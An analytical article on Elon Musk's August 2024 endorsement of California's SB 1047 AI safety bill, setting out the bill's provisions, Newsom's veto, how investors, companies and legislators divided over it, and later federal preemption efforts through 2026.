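# Elon Musk's Support for SB 1047 and Whether AI Regulation Split Tech Investors by Party

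## What SB 1047 required, and the claim that AI rules drove investors to Trump

On 26 August 2024, Elon Musk said California should "probably pass" SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He owned an AI company, xAI, and was campaigning for Donald Trump. The best-known venture capitalists backing Trump were fighting the bill, and according to a common account of the 2024 election, they had come to back him because they feared such rules. Musk is hard to fit into that account.

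SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was a leading opponent. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature, and cited AI policy among their reasons.

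### The final text of the bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and the developer estimated that this much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A startup that spent $20 million training its own model would have had no duties as a developer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

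The bill's duties all depended on its definition of "critical harm", which set a high threshold. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, along with other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

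Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol with trade secrets and sensitive passages blacked out, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

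Before releasing a model, the developer also had to test it, keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that raised the risk of critical harm, such as someone stealing the model or the model acting without a user's request.

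SB 1047 protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation if they took safety concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. The protection applied even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to think that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer and could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums come to $10 million and $30 million. A court would have judged whether the developer had taken "reasonable care" partly by comparing its safety plan with those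 of its peers. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, required large data centers to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and started planning for a public computing cluster.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Musk had voiced his support two days before the Assembly vote. The Senate approved the final version on 29 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times reported the veto under the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

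In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said he objected to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model, and would hold a large system to strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions". He did not dispute that the danger was real or that the state had a role in addressing it. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, and he pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

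### Why Andreessen and Horowitz said they chose Trump

By then the two founders of a16z had publicly supported Trump for more than two months. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their own podcast posted on 16 July, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' policies on Little Tech, their term for startups as opposed to the technology giants. Fortune (2024) reported that they made the 90-minute recording to explain themselves to partners, friends and family. Horowitz said, "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice."

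They gave three main examples of what they feared from a second Biden term. On AI, they objected to an executive order of Biden's which, as they read it, would decide who could run the most powerful computers and so hand the field to a few large companies. Andreessen called the result "an OPEC of AI". They also objected to regulating AI as a technology instead of regulating its uses, which they thought would end in bans on kinds of mathematics. Andreessen said that White House staff had answered by recalling how the government made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, and had added that it could do the same to any area of math it thought dangerous. (The complaint about regulating the technology and not its uses is close to the one Newsom made against SB 1047 that September.)

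Crypto was another grievance. Horowitz described a16z as the world's largest investor in blockchain companies, and Andreessen called the administration's treatment of that business a "brutal assault". Biden's Treasury had also proposed an annual 25 percent tax on unrealized capital gains, the rise in value of assets the owner has not sold, for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen argued that because founders' wealth is mostly in shares that are hard to sell, they would have to give up part of their companies each year to pay the tax, and that this would end venture capital. He called the proposal "sort of the final straw for me".

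The chapter list that FinTech Weekly printed roughly shows how much each subject mattered to them. AI policy took up nearly 20 minutes, crypto about 15 and startup taxes about 13. The AI chapters cover Biden's executive order, Trump's position and regulation in general. No chapter title mentions SB 1047, although the bill had passed the state Senate eight weeks earlier.

Antitrust law, which the government uses to block mergers, also belongs on the list, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile essay from mid-2026 that quotes the podcast at length. The quotations also show how much access mattered to the pair. They had asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the head of the agency that polices securities markets, and had tried and failed to see Biden. Trump gave them a three-hour dinner about ten days before they recorded. At the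 dinner they discussed the AI promise in his platform with him, and Horowitz came away with the message that AI was "very scary" but that the United States had to beat China to it. The platform pledged to repeal Biden's order and to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". According to The New York Review of Books, Horowitz said Trump wrote those words himself.

After the election, AI became a leading part of the explanation for investors' move to Trump. In a *New York Times* interview of 17 January 2025, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, Andreessen said that the Biden administration had tried to kill crypto and was preparing a similar campaign against AI, and that this was when "we realized we had to get involved in politics". He said he learned of the plans on a trip to Washington in May 2024, when senior White House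 staff told him and Horowitz that AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control and that there would be no startups. The *Times* headlined the interview "How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms".

The two versions are just about compatible, because the threat to AI could have drawn Andreessen into politics and the tax could then have decided which side he took. But both depend on how two men with a stake in the matter remember a private meeting, and Andreessen has also given a longer account. In a conversation at the Hoover Institution, recorded after the 2024 election, he traced his break with the Democrats to 2013, when young employees at the social media companies he had invested in turned to activism and those companies began to police hate speech and misinformation. By 2018 or 2019, he said, he was wondering what was going on, and the four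 years after 2020 completed the break. He made a similar complaint about AI, telling the *Times* that Democrats wanted it under political control so that it would produce no hate speech or misinformation. The critical harms that SB 1047 aimed to prevent were mass casualties, very large losses and dangers on that scale, not harmful speech.

### Three propositions in one claim

The realignment claim is that fear of AI regulation, including SB 1047, moved Silicon Valley investors toward Trump and toward blocking state AI laws. It combines three propositions, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

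The first, sorting, is that investors who backed Trump opposed AI rules while investors who backed Democrats favored them. It doesn't address their motives. Musk counts against it because he supported both SB 1047 and Trump. On 17 July 2024, David Sacks, another investor who backed Trump, posted a list of Trump's technology supporters that included Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz. A Democratic investor who opposed SB 1047 would count against it just as much.

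The causal claim is that fear of AI rules moved investors to Trump. Even a perfect split by party over AI rules would not establish this, since people often pick a party for one reason and then adopt its other positions. Andreessen's January 2025 account is the best direct testimony for the claim, and his "final straw" remark about tax is the hardest to reconcile with it. Techdirt's essay offers a rival explanation, that the investors wanted a president who would meet with them. It quotes Jason Calacanis, a technology investor, who was asked why his peers had been so upset with Biden and replied, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Calacanis was describing other people's motives, so this is weak evidence. The essay's second point is harder to dismiss. By mid-2026 Trump's administration had itself made Anthropic withdraw two models and OpenAI limit the release of another, and Techdirt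 could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice.

Result is the claim that these investors, once allied with Trump, drove the push to override state AI laws. For it to be true, the investors must have done some of the pushing, and the push must have been for something they wanted. It isn't enough that the president happened to agree with his donors.

### Federal preemption since 2025

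Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. SB 1047 included a clause saying it would not apply wherever federal law preempted it. No federal AI statute preempted it in 2024, but in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass one that would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with much. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language by November.

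Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. The federal government can use such an order to sue states and withhold money, but not to repeal state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made that argument against each federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

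In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. By then Colorado had replaced that act with a milder one. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled on their suits before the state replaced it.

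In Congress, preemption was no longer a purely Republican project, and proposals for it now included safety rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) for three years. A Senate draft went further on both preemption and safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe.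 SB 1047 did not give this last power to any California agency.

None of this was law at the end of November 2026. The leading House bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which SB 1047 covered. Trahan now wants the bill to set minimum standards and let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast expects the rewriting to continue in January, when Democrats take over the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that Trump could veto heavy regulation.

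## Musk's August 2024 endorsement and his earlier calls for AI regulation

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on Monday 26 August 2024 in a two-sentence post on X, which he owns. He wrote that backing the bill was "a tough call" and would "make some people upset", but that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". "For over 20 years ..." he explained in the second sentence, comparing AI to any other product or technology that might endanger the public. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* printed that sentence in full.

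Musk hedged his endorsement with "tough call", "probably", "all things considered" and "I think". He argued for regulating AI in general and mentioned none of the bill's provisions, so the post shows that he preferred SB 1047 to no law, but very little about his view of its audits, shutdown duty or penalties. In a follow-up he called backing it a "bitter pill", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). He also wrote that he was "just being consistent with what I've been saying for 20 years", and that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too".

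Musk endorsed SB 1047 while he was breaking with California's Democrats. He had endorsed Trump on 13 July, within about an hour of the assassination attempt on him in Pennsylvania. On 16 July he announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and he blamed a new state law that stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child changes gender identity. Business Insider noted that he and Wiener had already clashed over that law. On 12 August he hosted Trump for a long live conversation on X. He backed Wiener's bill two weeks later, and the Assembly passed it two days after that.

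SB 1047 had been public since February, and Wiener had weakened it by the time Musk endorsed it. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) listed the changes. Wiener had dropped the criminal penalties and a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and had limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. He had also replaced the requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a less strict one, that they take "reasonable care." Musk may have been waiting for a milder bill, or he may not have paid attention until the final week.

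Wiener accepted Musk's support. He told KQED, in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, that neither was a fan of the other, but "in this area, Elon and I have common ground". He thought the position fitted Musk's long history of advocating AI safety. About a month later, around the weekend of Newsom's veto, Musk called Wiener "an utter scumbag" on X, according to *Elon Musk on California's Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener* (Grimes, 2024), a California Globe article that took Musk's side. Musk was reacting to photographs of Wiener at a San Francisco street fair and to posts about his other legislation. The insult was unrelated to SB 1047, but it makes it hard to read the August post as a political alliance.

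### Twenty years, or ten

Musk said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, which would mean since 2004 or earlier. His earliest documented call appears to date from 24 October 2014, during an audience Q&A at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", which he suggested might operate "at the national and international level".

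The phrase "increasingly inclined" suggests that Musk was still forming his opinion. He had warned about AI earlier in 2014, telling CNBC in June that he had invested in the field to keep an eye on it and tweeting in August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", but he did not call for government action in either remark. His documented advocacy was therefore two months short of ten years old when he endorsed SB 1047. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, gave a similar figure when he interviewed Musk in November 2023, saying that Musk had been urging caution for "around a decade". Musk replied only that he had been "somewhat concerned for quite a while". An older remark could still turn up, and he may well have worried in private for longer, but there is no public record of his advocacy for half of the 20 years he claimed.

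In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Musk testified that he had warned President Obama about AI at a private meeting in 2015, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer challenged this account by asking whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Even on Musk's account, the meeting came after his remarks at MIT, so it would not show that he raised the issue any earlier.

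Musk made a much fuller case to US governors on 15 July 2017, at their summer meeting in Rhode Island. He said AI was a rare case in which government should be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive", according to the transcript published as e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said governments usually create an agency only after years of accidents and public outcry, which he thought would be too late for AI. Companies would not slow down by themselves, he said, because a competitor that built AI first would crush them and shareholders would demand to know why they had fallen behind. He wanted regulators to make every company pause until the regulators were convinced that it was safe to go on.

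That went further than SB 1047, which left the decision to release a model with its developer. Musk added, however, that he opposed overregulation. He was speaking to state governors but did not ask them to pass anything, and the American regulators he cited as examples to follow, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Environmental Protection Agency, are all federal.

Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, described Musk's speech as a call for "swift and decisive government intervention". Within three weeks, Musk had scaled back his request, saying that governments should begin by learning about the technology. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, found "a dose of pragmatism" in this new position.

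Musk kept to that order of events at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2018. He called for a "public body that has insight and then oversight" of AI developers, according to SXSW, the festival's organizer, but didn't say which government should set it up. Just before that, MedCity News reported, he had said, "I am not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight." He made an exception for AI because he considered it a danger to the public.

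In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and if the companies did not agree to one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The proposal was the most drastic measure Musk put his name to in these years, but he was one of more than 1,100 signatories, so the letter's wording is weaker evidence of his views than his speeches are. Later that year he launched xAI.

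Six months after the letter, on 13 September 2023, Musk joined other technology executives at a closed Senate forum on AI. According to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023), which cited CNBC, he called afterwards for a federal department of AI. He was more cautious in the remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, where he said that it was important to have a "referee" and that an independent agency like the FAA was "likely at some point", but that Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate. He described a slow process in which a group studies the situation and proposes rules, industry objects, and the parties reach a rough consensus that becomes law.

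At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, Musk described a referee with even less power. He told reporters that the aim was an independent body that could observe the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm", William James reported for Reuters. He said he didn't know what the fair rules would be. This time he was discussing international oversight, and in his conversation with Sunak, which Skeptic transcribed, he said that a safety effort without China would be pointless and that he had raised the subject with China's leaders himself. He thought it would be "very powerful" to let governments see what companies were doing and tell the public, even with no firm rules and no means of enforcing them.

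Musk also told Sunak that some people in Silicon Valley had never dealt with a regulator and feared that rules would crush innovation and slow them down. He granted that regulation would be annoying, but said he dealt with regulators all over the world through his car, rocket and satellite businesses and disagreed with "probably less than one percent" of their rules. Ten months later, venture capitalists were making much the same complaint about SB 1047, but Musk endorsed the bill.

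Musk had, as he said, wanted government oversight of AI for years before SB 1047 existed, but the bill differed from what he had asked for in two ways. When he publicly named a level of government, it was national or international, never a state. He had also usually wanted a regulator that would learn about AI before writing rules, whereas SB 1047 put duties on developers from the start, and Wiener had just removed the new regulator from the bill. The parts of the bill closest to Musk's idea of a referee were the requirements for outside audits and published safety plans, which would have let outsiders see what developers were doing.

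### Why he backed the bill

Long-held concern about AI is the simplest explanation for Musk's endorsement, and the best supported. Musk asked for oversight in 2014, before OpenAI existed and nearly a decade before he founded xAI, and he kept asking under presidents of both parties. Wiener, who had no reason to flatter him, found the endorsement consistent with that history. Musk's conduct as an AI developer is less consistent with it. Axios cautioned at the time that his motives might be more complicated, because he had called for a pause while his own AI work went ahead, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals". Concern about AI also doesn't explain why he chose this particular California bill, or why he endorsed it two days before a vote.

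Dan Hendrycks may have influenced Musk's endorsement. Hendrycks, an AI researcher, runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. (In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it.) He was also xAI's safety adviser, so he had both a stake in the bill and access to Musk. In an account of the campaign on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Musk's interest in the subject was not new, but that Hendrycks probably deserved much of the credit for this endorsement. Alexander introduced the point with "I imagine", so it is a guess, and he did not attribute it to any of his anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Neither Musk nor Hendrycks appears to have described a conversation about the bill.

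Even if Hendrycks did persuade Musk, Musk's concern could still have been sincere, since an adviser can persuade someone to support a particular bill by appealing to a conviction he already holds. There is also little sign that Hendrycks was acting for xAI's benefit. According to Alexander, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in shares of an AI company after critics of the bill said the shares gave him a conflict of interest.

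The least flattering explanation for Musk's endorsement is his rivalry with OpenAI, which had come out against SB 1047 the week before. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) recounted that Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued the company twice by August 2024. OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, made a broader version of this argument at the 2026 trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) summarized it as a claim that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". Savitt was paid to make Musk look bad, but anyone can check the pattern against the dates. The pause letter came when OpenAI led the field and Musk had no competing product. The 2014 and 2017 calls fit the theory poorly, because OpenAI did not exist in 2014 and Musk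 was not yet competing with it in 2017.

The main objection to the rivalry theory, which Musk raised himself, is that the bill would have affected xAI too. Someone who only wanted to hurt a competitor would normally look for a rule that spared his own company. xAI had raised $6 billion that May and had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, so it was well placed to train a model above the bill's $100 million threshold. Musk had announced that he would move SpaceX and X out of California, but he did not mention xAI.

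This weakens the theory but doesn't disprove it. A company that is behind can gain from a rule that slows everyone if the leader has more to lose from delay. The costs of testing and auditing would also have been small compared with $6 billion. Musk may have thought the bill was right and also enjoyed that OpenAI opposed it. Such mixed motives are common, and public posts can't show how much each one mattered.

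Some evidence could help show whether Musk was moved by concern about AI safety or by rivalry with OpenAI. If he and Hendrycks exchanged messages about the bill before OpenAI announced its opposition, and Musk had already made up his mind, rivalry with OpenAI over the bill could hardly have been the cause. An internal xAI estimate of its compliance costs, compared with a guess at OpenAI's, would show whether he expected an advantage. His behavior toward other laws is easier to observe. If he was moved by concern, he should support safety rules that OpenAI also accepts, or that cost xAI more than its rivals, and should run xAI roughly as such rules would require even where no law makes him. Rivalry would give him no reason to do either. What Musk and xAI have done about AI laws since 2025 is therefore evidence about his motives in 2024, although he may have changed his mind since then.

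The evidence from before the endorsement suggests that Musk's concern about AI explains well why he was willing to support some AI law, but that it doesn't by itself explain why he supported SB 1047. Hendrycks's advice is the most plausible additional explanation, though nobody has documented it.

### What the endorsement did for the bill

Supporters valued Musk's endorsement more for his politics than for his expertise. Alexander wrote that it was the endorsement he was "most excited about". Opponents in Silicon Valley had been presenting SB 1047 as the work of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress", a description that could not plausibly apply to Musk, who built rockets and electric cars and was campaigning against the Democrats. On the day he posted his endorsement, London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's, sent a letter opposing the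 bill, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. The timing suited supporters who wanted to argue that the bill did not belong to one party.

It is unclear whether Musk's endorsement changed any votes. Hetzner called him "a powerful voice at a critical juncture", but the bill was already doing well in the legislature. The Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, three months before he endorsed it. In the final vote, three days after his post, the Senate approved the amended bill by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition had grown over the summer as companies and members of Congress campaigned against the bill, and the totals don't show whether Musk slowed that growth.

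The Assembly vote is a little harder to interpret because reports of the tally differ. KQED reported 41 to 16, and a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat chamber. By that count, one legislator swayed by Musk could have saved the bill. But *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the tally as 49 to 15, as does Alexander. Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call, which probably explains the difference. With 49 votes the bill had eight to spare, and no legislator seems to have named Musk as a reason for voting yes. Wiener's announcement quoted Hendrycks and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at length and left Musk out.

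Newsom still had to be persuaded, and he vetoed the bill a month later. His veto message does not mention Musk. Alexander blamed the veto on wealthy opponents who had spent years building ties to the governor. Musk had no such ties, and six weeks before he endorsed the bill, he had announced that he was moving two of his companies out of California.

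## How other investors, companies and politicians divided over the bill

Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, had the ties to the governor that Musk lacked. When opponents tried to recall Newsom in 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and rallied technology companies behind it, according to Astral Codex Ten. He had also supported Wiener. But *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that Conway fought SB 1047, on the same side as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Conway is an exception, on the Democratic side, to the pattern of investors dividing by party.

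### Investors by party

The table groups eight well-known technology investors and founders by whom they backed in 2024 and where they stood on SB 1047. "Unconfirmed" means there isn't enough evidence to tell, not that the person was neutral.

| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 | Position on the bill unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed Trump | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | David Sacks |
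| Backed the Democrats | | Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman | Vinod Khosla |
| 2024 choice unconfirmed | | Garry Tan | |

Horowitz's position on the bill is that of his firm, a16z. The firm led the campaign against SB 1047 and hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary that favored the bill. Horowitz is in the top row because he endorsed Trump in July, although in October he said he would also give to groups supporting Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Transformer describes Conway as a "Democratic mega-donor". Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, backed Harris, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten names him among the bill's influential opponents.

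In May 2026, Sacks lobbied Trump to drop a federal plan for testing AI models that was much milder than SB 1047. This is weak evidence that he opposed SB 1047, because Musk had supported that bill and reportedly lobbied against the federal plan too (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

If tech investors split over AI rules by party, those who backed Trump should have opposed the rules and those who backed Democrats should have favored them. Musk is the only known exception in the table among Trump's backers, but the table shows no Democratic backer who favored AI rules. The evidence is therefore weaker for the Democratic half of the claim than for the Trump half, which is the one Musk's critics and admirers argue about.

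The eight people in the table are not a representative sample, however, because they were included for being famous and, in most cases, for having campaigned. Investors who voted for Harris and quietly liked the bill had little reason to say so, so some probably exist even though their cell in the table is empty. Totals of venture capitalists' donations by party would better show how the whole profession leaned in 2024, but not what any donor thought about AI.

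### The companies

Among AI developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not a state, should make such policy, according to Ghaffary's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (2024). It also warned that heavy rules could drive businesses out of California, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Google and Facebook, which Meta owns, together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state officials in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum also covered dozens of other policies, so they spent less, perhaps much less, on SB 1047 alone.

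Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI with a reputation for caution, gave the bill qualified support. It had asked for extensive changes, and Wiener adopted several of them in August. Anthropic then said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs" and that it could feasibly comply, Ghaffary reported. Alexander also lists xAI as a supporter, probably because of Musk's posts.

Employees did not always agree with their employers. More than 110 current and former staff of the five leading AI companies endorsed SB 1047, according to an opinion article in The Guardian that argued for the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, recalling that the dispute "did start as an intra-tech fight". Hollywood celebrities and the screen actors' union later joined the supporters.

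OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest AI developers, lobbied against SB 1047. This counts against one popular argument against the bill, that the largest developers wanted it because it would shut out smaller rivals. Andreessen and Horowitz had made a similar complaint about Biden's executive order. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), written from the left, offered a simpler explanation, that AI companies do not want to be liable for harm their models cause and the bill would have made them liable. That fits the three companies well but does not explain the position of Anthropic, which would have faced the same kind of liability.

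### Democrats against Democrats

Wiener's most powerful political opponents belonged to his own party. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California signed an open letter asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. A partner at a16z was the first to publish the letter. The leading signatories, all from in or around Silicon Valley, were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees technology.

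Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support a state law, and she personally lobbied state legislators, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). She and the other signatories also said the bill would make developers follow technical guidance that did not yet exist. Transformer replied that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Khanna worried about California's lead in AI. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, said the bill would hurt the city's economy.

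Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill-informed" and urged Newsom to protect innovation. She relied on the congressional letter and on an article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li argued that the shutdown duty would devastate open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify, though in the final bill that duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Her article did not mention that she had founded an AI company with money from a16z. After the veto, Newsom chose Li as one of the experts who would help the state design other safeguards, KQED reported. He said that rigid requirements could have hurt California's own AI industry, an objection closer to Pelosi's than to his written complaint that the bill ignored smaller models.

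Wiener answered that his bill was "light-touch" and mostly wrote into law promises that the large companies had already made. He said he would support a federal law but did not expect one soon. He pointed out that California had acted before Congress on data privacy and net neutrality and could do so again.

The Guardian's article suggested less principled reasons for the Democratic opposition. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the technology industry, including nearly $1 million from Google. Pelosi's husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wiener was also likely to run for Pelosi's seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter. Pelosi's spokesperson replied that Pelosi owned no stocks and had no part in the transactions. These facts show that the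 opponents had something to gain, but not that it changed their minds. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley would hear the industry's arguments from constituents even if they took none of its money.

The Democrats who wanted Washington to set the rules argued that states should not regulate AI, a premise shared by the later push for federal preemption. Unlike Republicans in 2025, they did not ask Congress to block state laws before federal rules were in place.

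### The votes in Sacramento

State legislators divided by party much more clearly than investors did. California's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that the State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16. Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill, Republicans voted 9 to 2 against it, and 15 members did not vote. The two Republicans in favor were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

This official tally, seven votes above the minimum needed to pass, replaces the differing counts that news outlets and Wiener's office gave at the time.

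Republican opposition to SB 1047 was mild compared with other votes that afternoon. According to the same journal, all 17 Assembly Republicans and one Democrat voted against AB 1840, a Democratic housing bill, while only nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against SB 1047. Some of the party division over the AI bill was probably just the parties' usual disagreement about regulation.

The final Senate vote was 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy, one more in favor than Wiener's office announced. The Senate then had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats to become a Republican a few weeks earlier, as CBS News' *California District 4 Sen. Marie Alvarado-Gil switches to Republican party* reported. The vote did not split entirely by party, although the totals would fit a party-line vote with one Democrat absent. Josh Becker, a Democrat who represents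 part of Silicon Valley, voted no, so at most eight Republicans did.

Becker had voted for the bill in committee on 16 May, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). All five Democrats on that committee voted yes, and its two Republicans did not vote. Five days later only one senator of either party opposed the bill on the floor, so Republicans went from almost no opposition in May to firm opposition in August. Wiener weakened the bill during those months, so its text is unlikely to explain the change. The industry's campaign is a more likely explanation, though the vote totals cannot confirm it.

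### What voters told pollsters

Opponents of SB 1047 released a poll that the bill's supporters considered rigged. Alexander, a supporter, parodied the question as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. His parody is not evidence of the actual wording, and he did not give the result.

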